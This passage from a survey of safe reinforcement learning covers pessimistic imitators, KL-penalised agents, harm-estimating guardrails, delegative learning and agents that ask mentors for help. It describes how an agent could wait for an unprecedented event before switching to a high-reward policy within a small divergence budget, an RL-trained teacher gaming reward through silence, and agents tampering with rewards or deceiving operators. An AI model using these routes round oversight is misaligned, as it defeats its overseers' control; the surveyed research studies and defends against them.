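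The imitator ranks its models of the demonstrator by weight. A model enters the top set if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all the models ranked above it. The imitator takes each action with the lowest probability that any top model assigns to it, and asks the demonstrator for help the rest of the time. Suppose one top model assigns a probability of 90% to the demonstrator turning west and 10% to turning east, and another assigns 60% and 40%. The imitator then turns west with probability 60%, turns east with probability 10%, and asks for help the other 30% of the time.

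If the true model of the demonstrator has a prior weight of w, it stays in the top set forever with probability at least 1 − α/w. While it is there, the imitator never gives an action of its own a higher probability than the demonstrator would. The theorem on queries is:

E[sum of (query probability)³ over all steps] ≤ |A| × (24/w + 12) / α³

Here |A| is the number of actions. Since the sum is finite, queries become rare, although their total number can still be infinite. With two actions, w = 0.001 and α = 0.00001, which allows a 1% chance of losing the true model, the bound is about 5 × 10^19. This is so large that the imitator could query the demonstrator on every step of any real run. If the demonstrator first acts alone until w reaches 0.5, α can be 0.005 and the bound falls to 960 million. Cohen and colleagues call the dependence on α unfortunate and do not know whether a better bound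 exists.

Their simulated example needed far fewer queries. A travel agent chose restaurants for three demanding clients by answering four yes-or-no questions, such as whether the restaurant should have a Michelin star. The imitator had about 530,000 models of the agent's preferences and α = 10^−14. Over 32,768 steps, it made about 487 queries on average, querying on roughly 4% of the steps when a client wanted a recommendation. No client quit in any of the 20 runs, though each would have done so if the evidence that the recommendations did not fit their tastes had reached 100 to 1.

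Another theorem shows that if a bad event is unlikely enough when the demonstrator acts, it is also unlikely when the imitator acts, provided that the environment treats both the same and the true model stays in the top set. But with the same w = 0.001 and α = 0.00001, the bound for a 1,000-step run falls below 100% only if the event's probability under the demonstrator is below about 10^(−158 million). The theorem is therefore mainly useful for things the demonstrator would never do.

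If the models are programs that run in linear time, the imitator is computable, but it is still far too slow when the set of models is large. It also no longer optimizes for reward, so nothing in its objective favors improving on the demonstrator.

### Staying close to a learned imitator

An agent can also pursue reward while being penalised for departing from a trusted person's behaviour. Developers of language models commonly do this, using a model trained to predict human text in place of the person. They measure the departure by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average evidence an observer would gain that the agent rather than the predictive model was acting.

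*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen and colleagues) shows why replacing a person with a cautious learned imitator is a problem. Suppose the person never presses a certain button, but the imitator assigns pressing it a probability of 0.1% because it has too little data to be sure. An agent that copies the imitator exactly has zero divergence from the imitator but infinite divergence from the person.

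This agent is dangerous because of the same construction that made the pessimistic agent safe. For any model of the person, there is a copy that behaves identically until an unprecedented event E, then switches to a policy that earns nearly the maximum reward. Data from before E cannot distinguish the two, so a copy whose code is Δ bits longer keeps at least 2^(−Δ) times the weight of its original. An agent that waits for E and then adopts the high-reward policy diverges from the imitator by at most about Δ bits, however long it continues.

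With Δ = 20, the imitator gives the switch a probability of about one in a million, so switching adds about 14 nats of divergence (nats are the unit when using natural logarithms). The extra code contains the reward function, the check for E, a number needed to search for the policy and a small constant, none of which depends on how safe the person was.

More training data barely helps, since it only raises the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet happened. Cohen and colleagues prove that this complexity grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this to self-driving cars, which still meet new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

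They then looked for a similar effect in the language model Mixtral-8x7B. One copy played a student, and another, trained by reinforcement learning, played a teacher that earned reward when the student's replies sounded positive. The teacher had a total divergence budget of 10 or 20 nats for a conversation of 256 tokens (pieces of text).

The trained teachers learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned 0.5, so mutual silence earned steady reward. The teachers used most of their budget at the start to establish this pattern and needed little more to maintain it. A budget of 10 nats lets an agent always do something that the original model does once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one real teacher in 22,000 would behave like this, which suggests that the agent was further from real human behaviour than from the model of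 that behaviour.

When GPT-3.5 compared transcripts, it preferred the untrained model to the 10-nat teachers 85% of the time and to the 20-nat teachers 89% of the time. Lengthening the conversation without changing the total budget lowered the average divergence per token but did not make silence less frequent.

The experiment supports part of the theory by showing that an agent can use a small budget to move a language model into a simple pattern that people would rarely follow. It does not show an agent waiting for an unprecedented event, and silence is a simple pattern for reasons unrelated to its high reward. The experiment had only seven training runs, and the researchers discarded one because its agent earned much less reward than the others.

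They propose replacing the ordinary imitator with the pessimistic one. Its probabilities are never higher than the person's as long as the true model is in the top set, so a policy that keeps its divergence from the pessimistic imitator within a given budget also stays within that budget of the person. When no action fits the budget, the agent has to ask for help. Penalising divergence from an ordinary imitator is practical today but lacks this guarantee, and nobody knows how to compute the pessimistic version efficiently. Several separately trained models might approximate its top set, but Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to rely on that where a catastrophe is possible without a strong argument that the models cover all the relevant possibilities.

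### A guardrail that estimates harm

Bengio and colleagues move the pessimism out of the agent and into a guardrail, a separate program that can reject the agent's proposed actions. The agent itself can be of any kind. The guardrail has a set of theories about the world, each of which gives a probability of harm for every action, and it uses the same type of top set as the pessimistic imitator. If α is smaller than δ times the prior weight of the true theory, the following holds at every step and for every proposed action, with probability at least 1 − δ:

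P(harm | true theory) ≤ highest P(harm | theory) in the top set

The true theory stays in the top set with at least that probability, and the bound then follows as it did for the committee of wise people. If the observations are independent draws from a fixed distribution, the guardrail can instead use the theory with the highest product of weight and predicted probability of harm. That theory's prediction is eventually at least as high as the true probability. However, the theorem gives no way to tell when this point has been reached, and an agent that learns as it acts does not produce independent data.

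The experiment used a game with ten possible actions. Each action had ten random yes-or-no features, and a hidden list determined which features added to the reward. The game "exploded" if a single reward was above a threshold, so the highest-reward actions were the most dangerous. There were only 1,024 possible lists, so the computer could calculate all the weights exactly. The researchers ran 10,000 games of up to 25 steps and compared four guardrails: the two cautious ones, one that averaged over all theories, and one that was given the true theory.

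With α close to zero, the guardrail based on the top set prevented nearly all explosions by rejecting almost every action, so the agent earned little. At moderate values of α, it performed much like the simple average. At high values, it usually underestimated the risk of actions that had a 50% chance of causing an explosion. All 1,024 lists were equally likely at the start, so a 1% limit on δ requires α to be below about 0.00001. The agent could earn more with a higher α, but only by giving up the theorem's guarantee, which disappears entirely above α = 1/1,024.

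Even the cheating guardrail allowed many explosions when it accepted any action with a risk of up to 10%. If every action carried a 10% risk, the chance of an explosion within 25 steps would be about 93%.

This method works with exact calculations in a tiny world, but it no longer protects against harms that nobody has specified or supplied data about. The guardrail also has no mentor to defer to, so a game ended if it rejected every action. Bengio and colleagues list further problems, including how to limit excessive caution and how to find the most cautious plausible theory quickly. If a neural network estimates the risk, the agent might also learn to exploit the network's errors.

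### Training a predictor to act as the guardrail

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes a large-scale version called Scientist AI, a system that predicts the consequences of actions but has no goals of its own. As a guardrail, it would reject an action if the estimated probability of harm exceeded a threshold. It could also reject questions about nearly impossible situations, where its estimates would be unreliable.

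In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) address the risk that a neural network underestimates harm. They train the network to approximate the Bayesian posterior, without rewarding any prediction for its effects on the world. The guardrail compares the log-odds of harm if the system answers with the log-odds if it stays silent, and the system withholds the answer if the difference exceeds its threshold. For example, if the probability of harm is 1% with an answer and 0.1% without one, the difference is about 2.3.

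The theorem gives an upper bound on the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor, meaning one that would cause too much harm even with the guardrail in place. To get past the guardrail, such a predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions. The theorem assumes that these predictors are rare among those that training could produce and that training does not favour them. It does not cover ordinary errors caused by too little data or computing power. The work also lists requirements for turning raw text into data that separate facts from people's claims, but does not provide a finished algorithm for doing this.

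This guarantee holds under the posterior, which may differ from the true world. If the data contain no sign that a certain kind of ice can break, an accurate predictor may rate driving on it as safe. Cohen and Hutter's agent could still refuse to be the first to drive there, because it gives weight to worlds where something new ends all reward. It could do this without any data about ice, but nobody can yet compute with the set of world-models it would need.

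## Delegative reinforcement learning with a human advisor

In delegative reinforcement learning, the agent has a finite list of hypotheses, which a computer can check one by one, instead of the pessimistic agent's vast set of world-models. Kosoy (2019) proves that such an agent can earn nearly as much reward as the best policy for the true environment, even if there are traps, by occasionally letting an advisor choose the action. Regret in this section is measured against that policy. Cohen and Hutter's theorem guarantees only that their agent eventually does about as well as its mentor.

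The idea of a learning agent that asks for help goes back to Clouse in 1997, but Kosoy knew of no regret bound for such an agent before her own.

### Hypotheses about the world and the advisor

The environment is an MDP with finitely many states and actions. The agent sees the current state and knows the reward in each state, but it doesn't know the transition rule or how the advisor behaves. It starts with N hypotheses, each pairing a transition rule with an advisor policy, and gives each a prior probability of 1/N. The theorem assumes that one of these hypotheses is correct.

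On each step, the agent either takes an ordinary action or delegates to the advisor. If it delegates, the advisor chooses an action, which has the same effect as if the agent had taken it. The agent then sees the advisor's choice and the next state.

Under every hypothesis, the advisor must be "ε-sane" for the environment in that hypothesis. This means that in every state:

- The advisor never takes an action that loses long-run value, so it never enters a trap.
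- With a probability greater than ε, it takes an action that is optimal for an agent that plans far enough ahead.

Suppose a rover collects half a unit of data per day at its camp. One direction leads to a field, where it could collect one unit per day, and the other leads into sand, where it would never collect anything again. The field is to the west under hypothesis W and to the east under hypothesis E. Under both hypotheses, the advisor keeps the rover in camp on 80% of days and drives it to the field on the other 20%.

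This advisor is ε-sane for ε = 0.1, because a day in camp loses half a unit of data, which makes no difference in the long run, and 20% is more than ε. An advisor can therefore be slow or unambitious, as long as it never makes a fatal mistake.

### Why the agent cannot leave everything to the advisor

An agent that always delegated would avoid traps but might earn very little. Kosoy's example is an environment where every action is safe and only the rewards differ. With ten actions, an advisor that chooses at random is ε-sane for any ε below 0.1. If one action earns 1 and the others earn 0, this advisor earns 0.1 per step on average, so an agent that always delegates has a normalised regret (regret rescaled to lie between 0 and 1) of 0.9, however far ahead it plans.

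Kosoy's agent eventually stops delegating and takes the best action. But in Cohen and Hutter's coin-flip example, the proof guarantees only that their agent does slightly better than its random mentor.

### The algorithm

The agent divides time into intervals of T steps and does the following:

1. At the start of each interval, draw one hypothesis at random, with probabilities equal to the agent's current beliefs.
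2. On each step, find the action that the optimal policy for this hypothesis recommends.
3. If the advisor has a positive probability of taking that action under every surviving hypothesis, take it. Otherwise, delegate.
4. Update the beliefs by Bayes' rule, using the new state and any action the advisor took.
5. Discard every hypothesis whose probability has fallen below a threshold η, and rescale the others.

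If the agent discards the hypothesis it is following, then for the rest of the interval it takes any action that passes the test in step 3, and delegates to the advisor when no action passes.

Step 3 keeps the agent out of traps as long as the true hypothesis has not been discarded. In that case, any action that passes the test is one the real advisor might take, and the real advisor never takes an action that leads into a trap. The agent need not have seen the advisor take the action, because the test uses only the agent's models of the advisor.

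Suppose the rover draws hypothesis W, under which driving west is best. The advisor would never drive west under hypothesis E, so the rover delegates. If the advisor stays in camp, the rover learns nothing, since that choice has a probability of 80% under both hypotheses. Once the advisor drives west, the rover can rule out E. Ruling out E takes five delegations on average, and more than 20 in only about 1% of runs.

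### How the agent can discard the truth

Without step 5, a hypothesis with a probability of one in a billion could force the agent to keep delegating. Discarding unlikely hypotheses lets the agent take calculated risks, and the proof also requires this step for technical reasons. But the agent may discard the true hypothesis, and step 3 then no longer protects the agent.

For example, suppose E is true and the weather also provides evidence. Each day is dusty with probability 60% under W and 40% under E. If the advisor stays in camp throughout and there happen to be 11 more dusty days than clear ones, the odds in favour of W reach about 86 to 1. With η = 1.4%, the rover discards E. Driving west now passes the test, so the rover drives into the sand.

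Each time the agent discards hypotheses, the true one is among them with a probability of at most η. The agent can discard hypotheses at most N − 1 times before none are left, so the probability that it ever discards the true one is at most η(N − 1). If it never discards the true hypothesis, it never causes a catastrophe by entering a trap.

This guarantee covers the whole run, but it averages over the N hypotheses, so the limit for any one of them is N times as high. With two hypotheses and η = 1.4%, the limit is 1.4% on average and 2.8% for either hypothesis alone.

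### The theorem

Let α = 1 − γ, so that 1/α is roughly the number of steps the agent plans ahead, and let |A| be the number of actions. If α is small enough, the agent's normalised regret, averaged over the N hypotheses, is at most

C × [ηN + t̄/T + √(αT ln N / η) + (αT ln N / η²)(1/ε + |A|)]

C is a fixed constant whose value the paper does not calculate. t̄ measures how much value a non-fatal error can lose. It is the average, across hypotheses, of the fastest rate at which the best achievable value changes with γ, starting from the worst state. A non-fatal error loses roughly αt̄ of normalised value. If the worst recoverable mistake were a ten-day detour, t̄ would be about 10.

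Designers can choose η and T. A lower η makes it less likely that the agent discards the truth, but it has to delegate more often. Longer intervals reduce the second term but increase the third and fourth. Kosoy's choice balances these effects by making η proportional to α^(1/4) and T proportional to α^(−1/4). The following bound then holds for each of the N hypotheses:

regret ≤ C × [N⁶ ln N × (1/ε + |A|) × (t̄ + 1)]^(1/4) × α^(1/4)

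The number of delegations grows as α^(−1/4). If the agent plans 10,000 times further ahead, the number of delegations rises tenfold, but their share of all steps falls by a factor of 1,000. The bound on normalised regret falls to a tenth of its previous value.

### Two hypotheses and a hundred

For example, if α = 10⁻⁸, the agent plans about 100 million steps ahead. If also ε = 0.1, t̄ = 1 and there are two actions, the regret bound without C is about 0.06 for two hypotheses and about 32 for 100 hypotheses. Normalised regret can never exceed 1, so the second bound is uninformative.

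The four terms of the average bound show where the loss comes from. Kosoy's formulas give η ≈ 0.014 and T ≈ 70 for two hypotheses, and η ≈ 0.003 and T ≈ 6 for 100 hypotheses.

| Term | Source of the loss | N = 2 | N = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ηN | Discarding the true hypothesis | 0.029 | 0.32 |
| t̄/T | Non-fatal errors that carry over into later intervals | 0.014 | 0.16 |
| √(αT ln N / η) | Following wrong hypotheses while learning | 0.006 | 0.009 |
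| (αT ln N / η²)(1/ε + \|A\|) | Poor choices by the advisor | 0.029 | 0.32 |

For 100 hypotheses, the terms add up to about 0.8, so even the average bound is barely informative. The bound for each hypothesis is much worse because Kosoy again has to multiply the average by N. Kosoy also combines the four terms into one by adjusting C.

α would have to be about 10⁻¹⁹ to bring the bound for 100 hypotheses down to 0.06. One hundred hypotheses is also very few. A map with 20 patches of ground, each either firm or sandy, gives about a million hypotheses, and the same bound would then require an α of about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁴. Kosoy expects other bounds to be possible, for example in terms of the numbers of states and actions, but leaves them for future work.

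Designers may also want a much lower risk of discarding the true hypothesis. With two hypotheses, limiting that risk to one in a million requires η = 10⁻⁶. If T stays at 70, α has to fall to about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ to keep the last term at 0.029. Otherwise the agent may still be safe, but the theorem no longer shows that it earns much reward.

### Why the agent eventually stops asking

The proof relies on each delegation giving the agent information about which hypothesis is true. The agent starts with ln N nats of uncertainty and delegates only when the surviving hypotheses disagree about the advisor. The hypothesis the agent is following gives the advisor a probability above ε of taking the recommended action, while at least one other hypothesis gives it zero probability. Both hypotheses have weight at least η, so the advisor's choice is informative on average.

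A delegation therefore reduces the agent's expected uncertainty by at least

η × ln(1 + ε(1 − ε)^(1/ε − 1))

For ε = 0.1 and η = 0.014, this is about 0.0005 nats. Two equally likely hypotheses start with 0.69 nats of uncertainty, so the expected number of delegations is at most about 1,300. The rover at its camp needed only five, but the bound also has to cover advisors whose behaviour is much less revealing and hypotheses that have almost been discarded.

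This count applies to an imaginary version of the problem in which a signal reveals the true hypothesis whenever the agent is about to discard it. The real agent behaves identically unless it discards the true hypothesis, so Kosoy adds a term proportional to ηN to cover the difference.

A similar argument limits the reward the agent loses by following a wrong hypothesis. The agent loses reward only if the optimal policy for that hypothesis earns less than the truly optimal one, and in that case the rewards are evidence about which hypothesis is true. Errors in one interval also cannot ruin the next, because every action the agent takes is safe. An interval can leave the agent in a state worth about αt̄ less than the one it could have been in, and roughly 1/(αT) intervals matter before discounting makes the rest negligible. Multiplying the loss per interval by the number of intervals gives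 the term t̄/T.

### When the assumptions are wrong

Designers have to supply the list of hypotheses, including an advisor policy for each one. If they consider 100 possible environments and ten styles of advisor, the list already has 1,000 entries. Designers also have to fix γ in advance, since η and T depend on it.

An incorrect advisor model can be fatal. If the rover's models wrongly give the advisor any chance of driving into the sand, however small, that action passes the test in step 3. The models can also wrongly give an action zero probability. If the real advisor slips even once and takes an action that has zero probability under the hypothesis with the true transition rule, Bayes' rule eliminates that hypothesis. If the slip eliminates every hypothesis, the update requires dividing by zero, and the paper doesn't specify what the agent does then.

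A person who is merely very careful is not ε-sane, because the definition requires the probability of a fatal action to be exactly zero. Plaut and colleagues' alternative approach does not need a list of hypotheses, but their agent has to judge how similar a new state is to familiar ones.

### Asking what a policy would do

Maillard and colleagues' *Active Roll-outs in MDP with Irreversible Dynamics* (2019) addresses the same problem with a different kind of help. The learner specifies a policy and requests a "roll-out", a record of what happens when that policy runs, rather than asking someone to choose an action. The algorithm requests roll-outs only when necessary.

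In a large class of multichain MDPs, the algorithm by Maillard and colleagues has regret of order √T after T steps and uses a number of roll-out steps proportional to log T. Kosoy's bounds, converted to totals over T steps, are of order T^(3/4) for regret and T^(1/4) for delegations. For 100 million steps, ignoring all constants, this gives 10,000 units of regret and about 18 roll-out steps for Maillard and colleagues, compared with a million units of regret and 100 delegations for Kosoy. The comparison is rough because Maillard and colleagues use their own measure, "active regret", while Kosoy's regret is discounted. In grid-world experiments, Maillard and colleagues' algorithm did better than R-Max and UCRL, two standard algorithms for environments where every mistake is recoverable.

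The two kinds of help suit different situations. An advisor can refuse to drive towards a cliff without knowing exactly what would happen there, but a roll-out of a policy that drives towards the cliff has to include the fall, which requires an accurate simulator or an expendable rover.

### Corrupted states

Kosoy published several versions of the theory as forum posts before the 2019 paper. Some cover problems the paper leaves out, such as an agent that tampers with its reward or manipulates its advisor.

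*Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor* (Kosoy, 2017) divides states into corrupt and uncorrupt. In a corrupt state, the reward signal and the advice may be completely unreliable. For example, somebody may have hacked the rover's radio, or the rover may have learned to deceive its operator. The advisor has to be ε-sane only in uncorrupt states, where it must never take an action that could lead to a corrupt state. Any two hypotheses must also assign the same reward to any situation that both classify as uncorrupt.

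For a finite list of hypotheses, the post proves that regret still shrinks as α^(1/4). The proof replaces all corrupt states with a single state where the reward is zero forever. This makes corruption an ordinary trap, so the original theorem applies.

MIRI, the Berkeley research institute that supported the 2019 work, says of this result that, under certain assumptions, the agent's reward and advice channels will never be corrupted. It adds that the general protection against traps also covers harmful changes the agent might make to itself. "Never" is too strong for the finite-horizon algorithm, which can still discard the true hypothesis. Much of the protection also comes from assuming that the advisor would never cause corruption. The result is more rigorous than Cohen and Hutter's informal argument about seizing a keyboard, but their argument does not rely on that assumption.

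A reader objected that the post's results seemed to apply only to ergodic MDPs, because one proof removes all states that the agent cannot reach from its starting state. This looks like a misunderstanding, since the proof keeps any trap that the agent can reach from the start, even though the agent cannot get back out.

### Hidden rewards and advisors who make mistakes

In an earlier post, *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Kosoy considers an agent that cannot see its rewards and has to infer them from the advisor's choices. The environment need not be an MDP, and the list of hypotheses can be infinite. But this requires a much better advisor, one that is most likely to choose the best action and less likely to choose an action the more value that action loses.

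Such an advisor can occasionally make a fatal mistake. Let β measure how reliably it avoids losses, and let t be the agent's planning horizon. According to a reader's explanation of the proof, the agent delegates on at most about t^(2/3) steps, and each delegation has an expected loss of about 1/β. The total loss therefore vanishes only if β grows faster than t^(2/3). An advisor with a fixed chance of a fatal error on every delegation would not meet this condition, since the agent delegates more times as its horizon grows.

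The theorem also covers corruption if it is "avoidable", meaning that the agent can delay it for a long time without losing much value. Another comment points out that this condition can be trivial. It can exclude only events that do lasting harm, so being hit in the face by a brick on the second step is formally "avoidable" even if it is certain to happen.

Kosoy acknowledges that it is unrealistic to assume the advisor knows the true environment. But as in the two-environment problem, somebody has to know something about which actions are fatal, so Kosoy considers an advisor that has beliefs instead of certain knowledge. If the agent correctly treats these beliefs as well calibrated, it eventually does as well as possible according to those beliefs. For example, if the advisor is 99% sure that west is safe and cannot check, the agent may also drive west and be destroyed in the remaining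 1% of cases.

### Infinite lists of hypotheses

The posts extend their main results to countably infinite lists of hypotheses, but without a convergence rate. The proof uses the fact that the agent can learn every finite part of the list. An agent with a longer planning horizon can consider more hypotheses, so with a long enough horizon it will consider the true one, wherever it is on the list. Regret approaches zero as γ approaches 1, but nobody can tell in advance how close to 1 γ has to be. Since the finite bound is already vacuous for 100 hypotheses in the example above, the required horizon could be very long.

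If some agent can learn all the environments on an infinite list in this sense, so can an ordinary Bayesian agent that maximises expected reward and gives each environment a positive prior probability. With a suitable advisor, the Bayesian agent can avoid traps without worst-case planning, because delegating is worthwhile even when it is only maximising average reward.

Kosoy conjectures that the results for finite MDPs extend to a much larger class of environments, though not to arbitrary ones. Kosoy also expects the agent to have some resistance to an adversary who controls part of its prior, but does not bound the damage such an adversary could do.

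### Catastrophes that the advisor cannot prevent

An ε-sane advisor is a poor model of a person in a world that is already in danger. If a reactor has a small chance of exploding every hour until somebody repairs it, every hour of delay loses some long-run value, so an ε-sane advisor would have to start the best possible repair immediately. Kosoy regarded this as a serious defect, because the main purpose of the research was to use AI to prevent catastrophes that people could not prevent alone.

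*Catastrophe Mitigation Using DRL* (Kosoy, 2017) therefore adds dangerous states, where the advisor may lose a little long-run value on each step. Let δ be the rate of this loss, which is roughly the probability of a catastrophe per step, and let τ̄ be the expected time that the best policy needs to reach safety. If catastrophes are likely within the planning horizon but the best policy takes much less time than that, regret is of order

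δ × τ̄^(1/4) × α^(−3/4)

In Kosoy's example, the danger ends only when somebody carries out the correct plan, which is a string of n binary digits. Carrying out a wrong plan causes a catastrophe. The advisor does not know how to write the plan, so it adds a 0, adds a 1 or deletes the last digit at random. But it can recognise the correct plan once it is complete, and approves it with probability at least ε, while approving a wrong plan only with a tiny probability δ.

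With n = 30 there are about a billion possible plans. If δ is 30⁻⁵, or about 4 in 100 million, the advisor working alone would almost certainly suffer a catastrophe before finding the right plan. Someone who already knew the plan could carry it out in about 30 steps, with a risk of catastrophe of about one in a million.

The agent can succeed because each of its N hypotheses contains a candidate plan. It writes out one plan and delegates the final decision to the advisor. If the advisor keeps deleting the last digit, the agent becomes less confident in that hypothesis and eventually tries another plan. The agent outperforms its advisor by combining a short list of candidates, which the advisor lacks, with the advisor's ability to tell a good plan from a bad one. If there were a hypothesis for each of the billion plans, the theorem's assumption that N is fixed would no longer hold.

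The proven bound on the probability of failure shrinks only as n^(−1/4), with α and δ shrinking in step. Without the constant, the bound is 43% for n = 30 and does not reach 10% until n = 10,000. The theorem therefore shows that an agent can in principle prevent a catastrophe that its advisor could not, but it gives little assurance for modest-sized problems. The post proves the result for a finite list of hypotheses and states, without details, that it can be extended to infinite lists.

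The advisor must still be safe once the danger has passed. Kosoy considers this assumption fairly realistic because it requires only that the agent can bring about a situation that the advisor would endorse and that needs no further rescue.

### The wider research programme

Delegative learning became part of Kosoy's learning-theoretic research agenda. *My take on Vanessa Kosoy’s take on AGI safety* describes this agenda as "desiderata-first", meaning that researchers first define precise conditions for an algorithm to be safe, then look for algorithms that provably meet them. The essay also connects delegative learning with infra-Bayesianism, a theory Kosoy helped develop for agents whose hypotheses describe the world only in part. Such a theory could help relax the assumption that the true environment is among the agent's hypotheses.

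Kosoy later proposed a variant called timeline-driven delegative learning. A comment on the essay points out that this scheme still depends on people behaving well, for example by giving well-calibrated estimates of their chances of success. Another comment argues that any reasonable learning algorithm, including those that train deep neural networks, must have vanishing regret under some natural prior, even if nobody can describe that prior yet. Without a description of the prior, however, nobody can tell which traps the prior and the advisor would keep the agent out of.

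## Asking for help in unfamiliar states

Kosoy's agent has a finite list of hypotheses about an environment with finitely many states, so in a long enough run it could see what its advisor does in every state. But a rover on Mars never faces exactly the same state twice. Plaut and colleagues designed an agent for this situation. It compares its present state with those where it has already asked its mentor for help, and asks again if none is similar enough. It has no prior and no list of possible environments.

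Their first paper, *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, deals only with avoiding catastrophe. It leaves open whether an agent in an MDP with irreversible actions and no resets can also earn nearly as much reward as its mentor while asking for help less and less often. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* proves that it can, under certain assumptions. In this section, regret compares the agent with its mentor, who need not be optimal, when both start from the same state.

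On each step, the agent sees its state and decides whether to ask the mentor for help. If it asks, the mentor shows which action they would take in that state before the agent acts. The agent never observes rewards or risks, so it learns only from the mentor's answers. Plaut and colleagues chose this restriction because people can see whether a catastrophe has happened but not how probable it was.

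### Local generalisation

Let μ(s, a) be the probability that action a avoids catastrophe in state s, and let m(s) be the mentor's action there. Local generalisation is the assumption that, for some constant L and any two states s and s′,

|μ(s, m(s)) − μ(s, m(s′))| ≤ L × ‖s − s′‖

Both terms on the left are chances of avoiding catastrophe in state s. One is for the action the mentor would choose in s, and the other is for the action the mentor chose in s′. If the two states are close together, copying the action from s′ is nearly as safe as taking the mentor's action in s.

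Plaut and colleagues compare two spots on X-rays, one 3 mm wide and the other 3.1 mm. If the spots are otherwise alike, the risk of cancer is probably similar, so a decision that was right for one should be nearly as safe for the other. With L = 0.02 per millimetre, copying the decision would add at most 0.2 percentage points to the risk.

SafeOpt's Lipschitz constant limits how much the value of a setting can differ from its neighbour's. Local generalisation instead compares two actions in the same state. If the mentor always takes the safest action, local generalisation follows from Lipschitz continuity. The agent doesn't need to know L, which appears only in the bounds, but designers need a value for L to calculate how safe the agent will be over a particular run.

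Without local generalisation, no agent can reliably avoid catastrophe unless it keeps asking for help at a rate that never falls to zero. Suppose a rover's state is a number between 0 and 1, drawn uniformly at random on each of a million steps. The mentor always drives, except in one interval, unknown to the rover, that covers 1/10,000 of the range and where driving is fatal. If the rover asks 1,000 times, the chance that it ever asks inside the interval is at most 10%. But it will enter the interval about 100 times, and if it has never asked there, it has no reason to stop.

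Local generalisation rules out such a sudden danger. Every point in the interval is within 0.00005 of a state where the mentor drives, so with L = 1, driving at any of these points adds at most 0.00005 to the risk. Over 100 visits, the total added risk is about 0.25%.

### Why the mentor must be predictable

Even with local generalisation, small risks can add up if the mentor's policy is complicated enough. The first paper divides the range into many sections, each with its own safe action. An answer in one section can't be used to infer the safe action in another. The wrong action is harmless at the edges of a section and most dangerous in the middle, where the risk is the highest possible for the given L.

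With 10,000 sections and 1,000 questions, at least 9,000 sections go unanswered. If the rover guesses wrong in half of them, its risks over a million steps add up to about 11, and its chance of survival is about one in 77,000. The mentor is perfectly safe in this example. Plaut and colleagues prove that if the number of queries grows more slowly than the number of steps, the worst-case probability of catastrophe approaches 1, even if the agent knows L and all the states in advance.

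They therefore assume that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class with a finite VC dimension. For two actions, the VC dimension is the size of the largest set of states on which the policies in the class can produce every combination of actions. Suppose the mentor drives on every slope below some unknown angle and stops on steeper ones. The class of all such policies has VC dimension 1, because none of them stops on a gentle slope and drives on a steeper one. In the example with sections, the VC dimension grows with the number of sections.

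The states must also be somewhat unpredictable. On each step, no set of states may be more than 1/σ times as likely as it is under some fixed distribution, such as the uniform one. If σ is 1, the states are independent draws from that distribution. If a rover on a one-kilometre track is equally likely to land anywhere within a metre of its intended position, σ is 0.002 relative to the uniform distribution.

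If an adversary can choose each state exactly, the theorem instead requires a finite Littlestone dimension, a stricter measure of complexity. Even the class of slope rules has infinite Littlestone dimension, because the adversary can keep presenting a slope in the middle of the range where the mentor's limit might lie and make the agent's guess wrong each time.

### The algorithm

The agent has a default algorithm, which predicts the mentor's action from earlier answers. On each step, it does the following:

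1. Compute the default action for the present state.
2. Among the states stored in memory, find the nearest one where the mentor chose that same action.
3. If it is further away than a threshold ε, or there is no such state, ask the mentor, take the mentor's action and store the state and the answer.
4. Otherwise, take the default action.

The agent also asks at random, with probability k/T on each of the T steps, and uses these answers to improve the default algorithm.

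Suppose an agent has to decide whether each spot on an X-ray needs a biopsy. It has asked a doctor about two spots, and the doctor chose to wait for the 3 mm one and to do a biopsy for the 4 mm one. The threshold is 0.2 mm, and the default action in all three cases below is to wait:

| New spot | Nearest spot where the doctor waited | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1 mm | 0.1 mm away | Waits |
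| 3.5 mm | 0.5 mm away | Asks |
| 4.1 mm | 1.1 mm away | Asks |

The third spot is only 0.1 mm wider than one the doctor has seen. But the doctor chose a biopsy for that one, so it provides no evidence that waiting is safe.

### Why the total risk has to vanish

Plaut and colleagues require subconstant regret, which means the total excess risk over the run, not just the average per step, must approach zero as the horizon T grows.

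With an optimal mentor, every mistake adds to the total and nothing reduces it during a run. But the total is smaller for agents designed for longer runs, because designers choose ε and k according to T. A rover built for a trillion steps, for example, has a stricter threshold than one built for a million.

The proof starts from a standard learning problem where catastrophe is impossible and reaches MDPs with traps in three steps. Each step is a reduction, which shows that an algorithm for one problem can be used to solve a harder one.

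### Learning from a sample of answers

In the standard problem, the learner finds out the mentor's action after every step. Under the assumptions above, a known algorithm makes on the order of d log T + 1/σ mistakes, where d is the VC dimension. It replaces the policy class with a long finite list of policies and gives each one a weight. At each step, it chooses an action at random in proportion to the weights, then reduces the weight of every policy that disagreed with the mentor.

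An agent that asked on every step would never become independent. The first reduction lets it learn only from random queries, about k in total. These steps are a fair sample of the run, so if the algorithm makes five mistakes on 10,000 sampled steps, it should make about 500 over a million. In general, the number of mistakes is on the order of

(T/k) × (d log k + 1/σ)

Many learning algorithms only guarantee a limit of about √T mistakes, which would be too many for the later steps of the proof. The better bound is possible because the class includes the mentor's policy, which always predicts the mentor correctly.

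### Making each mistake cheap

The second reduction adds the familiarity check. Suppose the agent takes its default action without help. The mentor must have chosen the same action in some stored state s′ within a distance ε. By local generalisation,

μ(s, default action) = μ(s, m(s′)) ≥ μ(s, m(s)) − Lε

The default action may be wrong, but it adds at most Lε to the risk. The total excess risk is therefore at most Lε times the number of mistakes.

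The check must not lead to too many queries. The number of queries in unfamiliar states where the agent's default action is wrong is already limited. When the default action is right, the state must be more than ε away from every earlier unfamiliar state where the agent asked and the same default action was right. Only a limited number of such states fit into a bounded space, roughly (D/ε)^n per action, where n is the number of dimensions and D is the largest distance between two states the agent visits.

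With one dimension and L, d and σ all equal to 1, Plaut and colleagues' choices of ε and k give the following orders of magnitude, leaving out unknown constants:

| | A million steps | A trillion steps |
|---|---|---|
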